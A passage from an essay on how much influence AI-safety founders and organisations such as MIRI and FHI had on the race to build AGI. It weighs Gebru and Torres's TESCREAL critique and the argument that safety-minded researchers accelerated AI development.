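Safety teams inside the leading companies depended on the companies' founders. Transformer reports that in the early 2010s, DeepMind and similar organizations offered researchers more money, time and prestige for alignment work than universities could. Without such founders, the people Google or Microsoft hired to make models reliable would probably have answered to product managers. The founders' influence may be fading, because around 2022, as commercial pressure grew, the companies began restricting what their researchers could publish.

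### Critics who agree about the influence

Some of the field's harshest critics credit these circles with more influence than most of their admirers do. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who says Google fired her over her concerns about language models, and Émile Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist. They group seven overlapping movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *TESCREAL*, Torres says the race to build AGI came out of these movements, which have been enormously influential in Silicon Valley since about 2015. In a 2022 essay for *Wired*, Gebru wrote that effective altruism had gained "alarming levels of influence" and was driving AI's research agenda.

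Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* records a 2023 event at which Gebru and Torres discussed this history. Gebru said that more than ten years earlier, people with these ideas had been fringe figures whom an AI researcher could avoid. She said companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI then brought them together with deep learning researchers, and they were soon at the forefront of the funding. Torres recalled that the community had struggled to interest people like Hinton and Bengio in superintelligence. That fits Bengio's own account that ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind, though Gebru attributed the change to his talking with Max Tegmark.

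Gebru and Torres are useful sources on the influence of MIRI and FHI because, as critics, they gain nothing by praising either one. They can still exaggerate, since a powerful target seems more worth attacking. Their argument is also about a whole milieu that goes back to the early 1990s, and the more influence they attribute to that milieu, the more replaceable any one organization within it looks. If the Extropians, Kurzweil's readers and Ben Goertzel's AGI enthusiasts were all pushing in the same direction, the race to build AGI would probably have begun without either institution.

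Gebru and Torres argue that the influence was harmful. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes their 2024 paper, which traces the wish to create superior beings back to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century. The paper also argues, independently of this history, that a system meant to do everything has no defined use, so nobody can design adequate tests of what it should and should not do. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with a limited, stated purpose instead. They add that companies escape blame for exploited workers and unsafe products by presenting themselves as guardians against a future catastrophe. *Whose Safety?* (2026) takes up the critique and argues that the humanity these movements hope to save does not really include Black and marginalized people.

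The engineering argument is the strongest of these, and someone can accept it without believing anything about eugenics. Many alignment researchers also worry that nobody can test general systems properly. They mostly try to invent better tests, whereas Gebru and Torres would stop building the systems.

Gebru and Manheim would expect very different things from a world without the extinction debate. Gebru thinks warnings about a distant apocalypse let people dismiss present harms, and she notes that when CNN asked Hinton about her concerns, he treated them as minor compared with his own. Without those warnings, bias and working conditions might have had more of the public's attention. In Manheim's quiet world, they get less. Journalists still report toxic answers and data leaks, but no larger story connects them, so readers accept each one as something that just happens. Neither has direct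 evidence, though the British alignment programme and the Australian statements suggest that governments can at least mention both kinds of harm, and perhaps worry about both.

Even by the movement's own standards, its founders could deserve credit for the cause without having done good overall. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a reply to Matthews, henryaj argues that people who feared AI helped build it. They developed training from human feedback and showed that larger models improve predictably, which made huge investments look safe. henryaj admits that all this might have happened anyway, but Altman has made a similar claim about Yudkowsky's part in founding the companies. If the commenter is right that AI would otherwise be six months to a year behind, the founders of the cause also used up some of the time they wanted for solving the problem.
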